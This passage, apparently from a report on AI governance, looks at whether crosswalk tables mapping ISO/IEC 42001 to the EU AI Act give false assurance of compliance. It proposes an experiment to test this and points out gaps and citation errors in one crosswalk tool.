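The documents therefore give good reason to infer that a mapping can create false assurance of compliance, but this effect has not been measured. ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act require different things, many tables don't show how the elements they match differ, and vendors publish coverage figures that are easy to misread. But experienced compliance officers may already know this and use the tables only to find relevant text.

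A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect. Researchers could give two groups of compliance staff the same file of evidence about an AI system. One group would get a crosswalk with bare links, and the other a crosswalk that also described what each link leaves out. Both groups would decide whether the provider meets Article 9, and lawyers who hadn't seen either crosswalk would answer the same question. If the first group wrongly found compliance much more often than the second, that would be direct evidence that bare links create false assurance.

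### What crosswalks are good for

The strongest argument for crosswalks is that they help people reuse existing work when they adopt a new framework. In Dhiman's credit-scoring example, a bank can use the same bias evaluations, model documentation and decision logs for ISO certification, internal risk management and the AI Act. Finding an existing document is faster than writing a new one, but someone still has to check that it meets each set of requirements.

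The law also allows some of this reuse. If other EU law already requires a provider to have internal risk management processes, Article 9(10) lets it combine them with the Act's requirements. The draft of EN 18286 doesn't require a separate quality management system, so providers can add to what they already have. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* similarly recommends that companies keep their existing information security controls, supplement some of them and add new ones for risks specific to AI.

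Companies may have a commercial incentive to reuse their ISO/IEC 42001 work and skip the additional duties in the EU AI Act. However, a company without a crosswalk could neglect the same duties, and a table that shows what is missing would at least make them harder to overlook.

The *Interactive Compliance Crosswalk Tool* does this for 30 topics across the Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It grades links as strong, partial or indirect, and lists five parts of the Act with no equivalent in the two voluntary frameworks:

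- CE marking and the declaration of conformity
- registration in the EU database
- third-party assessment for certain systems
- duties for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk
- market surveillance and enforcement

This list is more useful than a single coverage percentage, but "5 True Gaps" doesn't mean a company has met the other 25 topics, because partial and indirect links also leave work to do. Market surveillance is a power of the authorities, so a company can't close that gap.

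The tool has some errors. It still gives August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply. It also cites Article 44 for third-party assessment, although Article 43 sets out the assessment procedures and Article 44 covers the certificates. A user might look up the wrong article, but would still learn that some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale.
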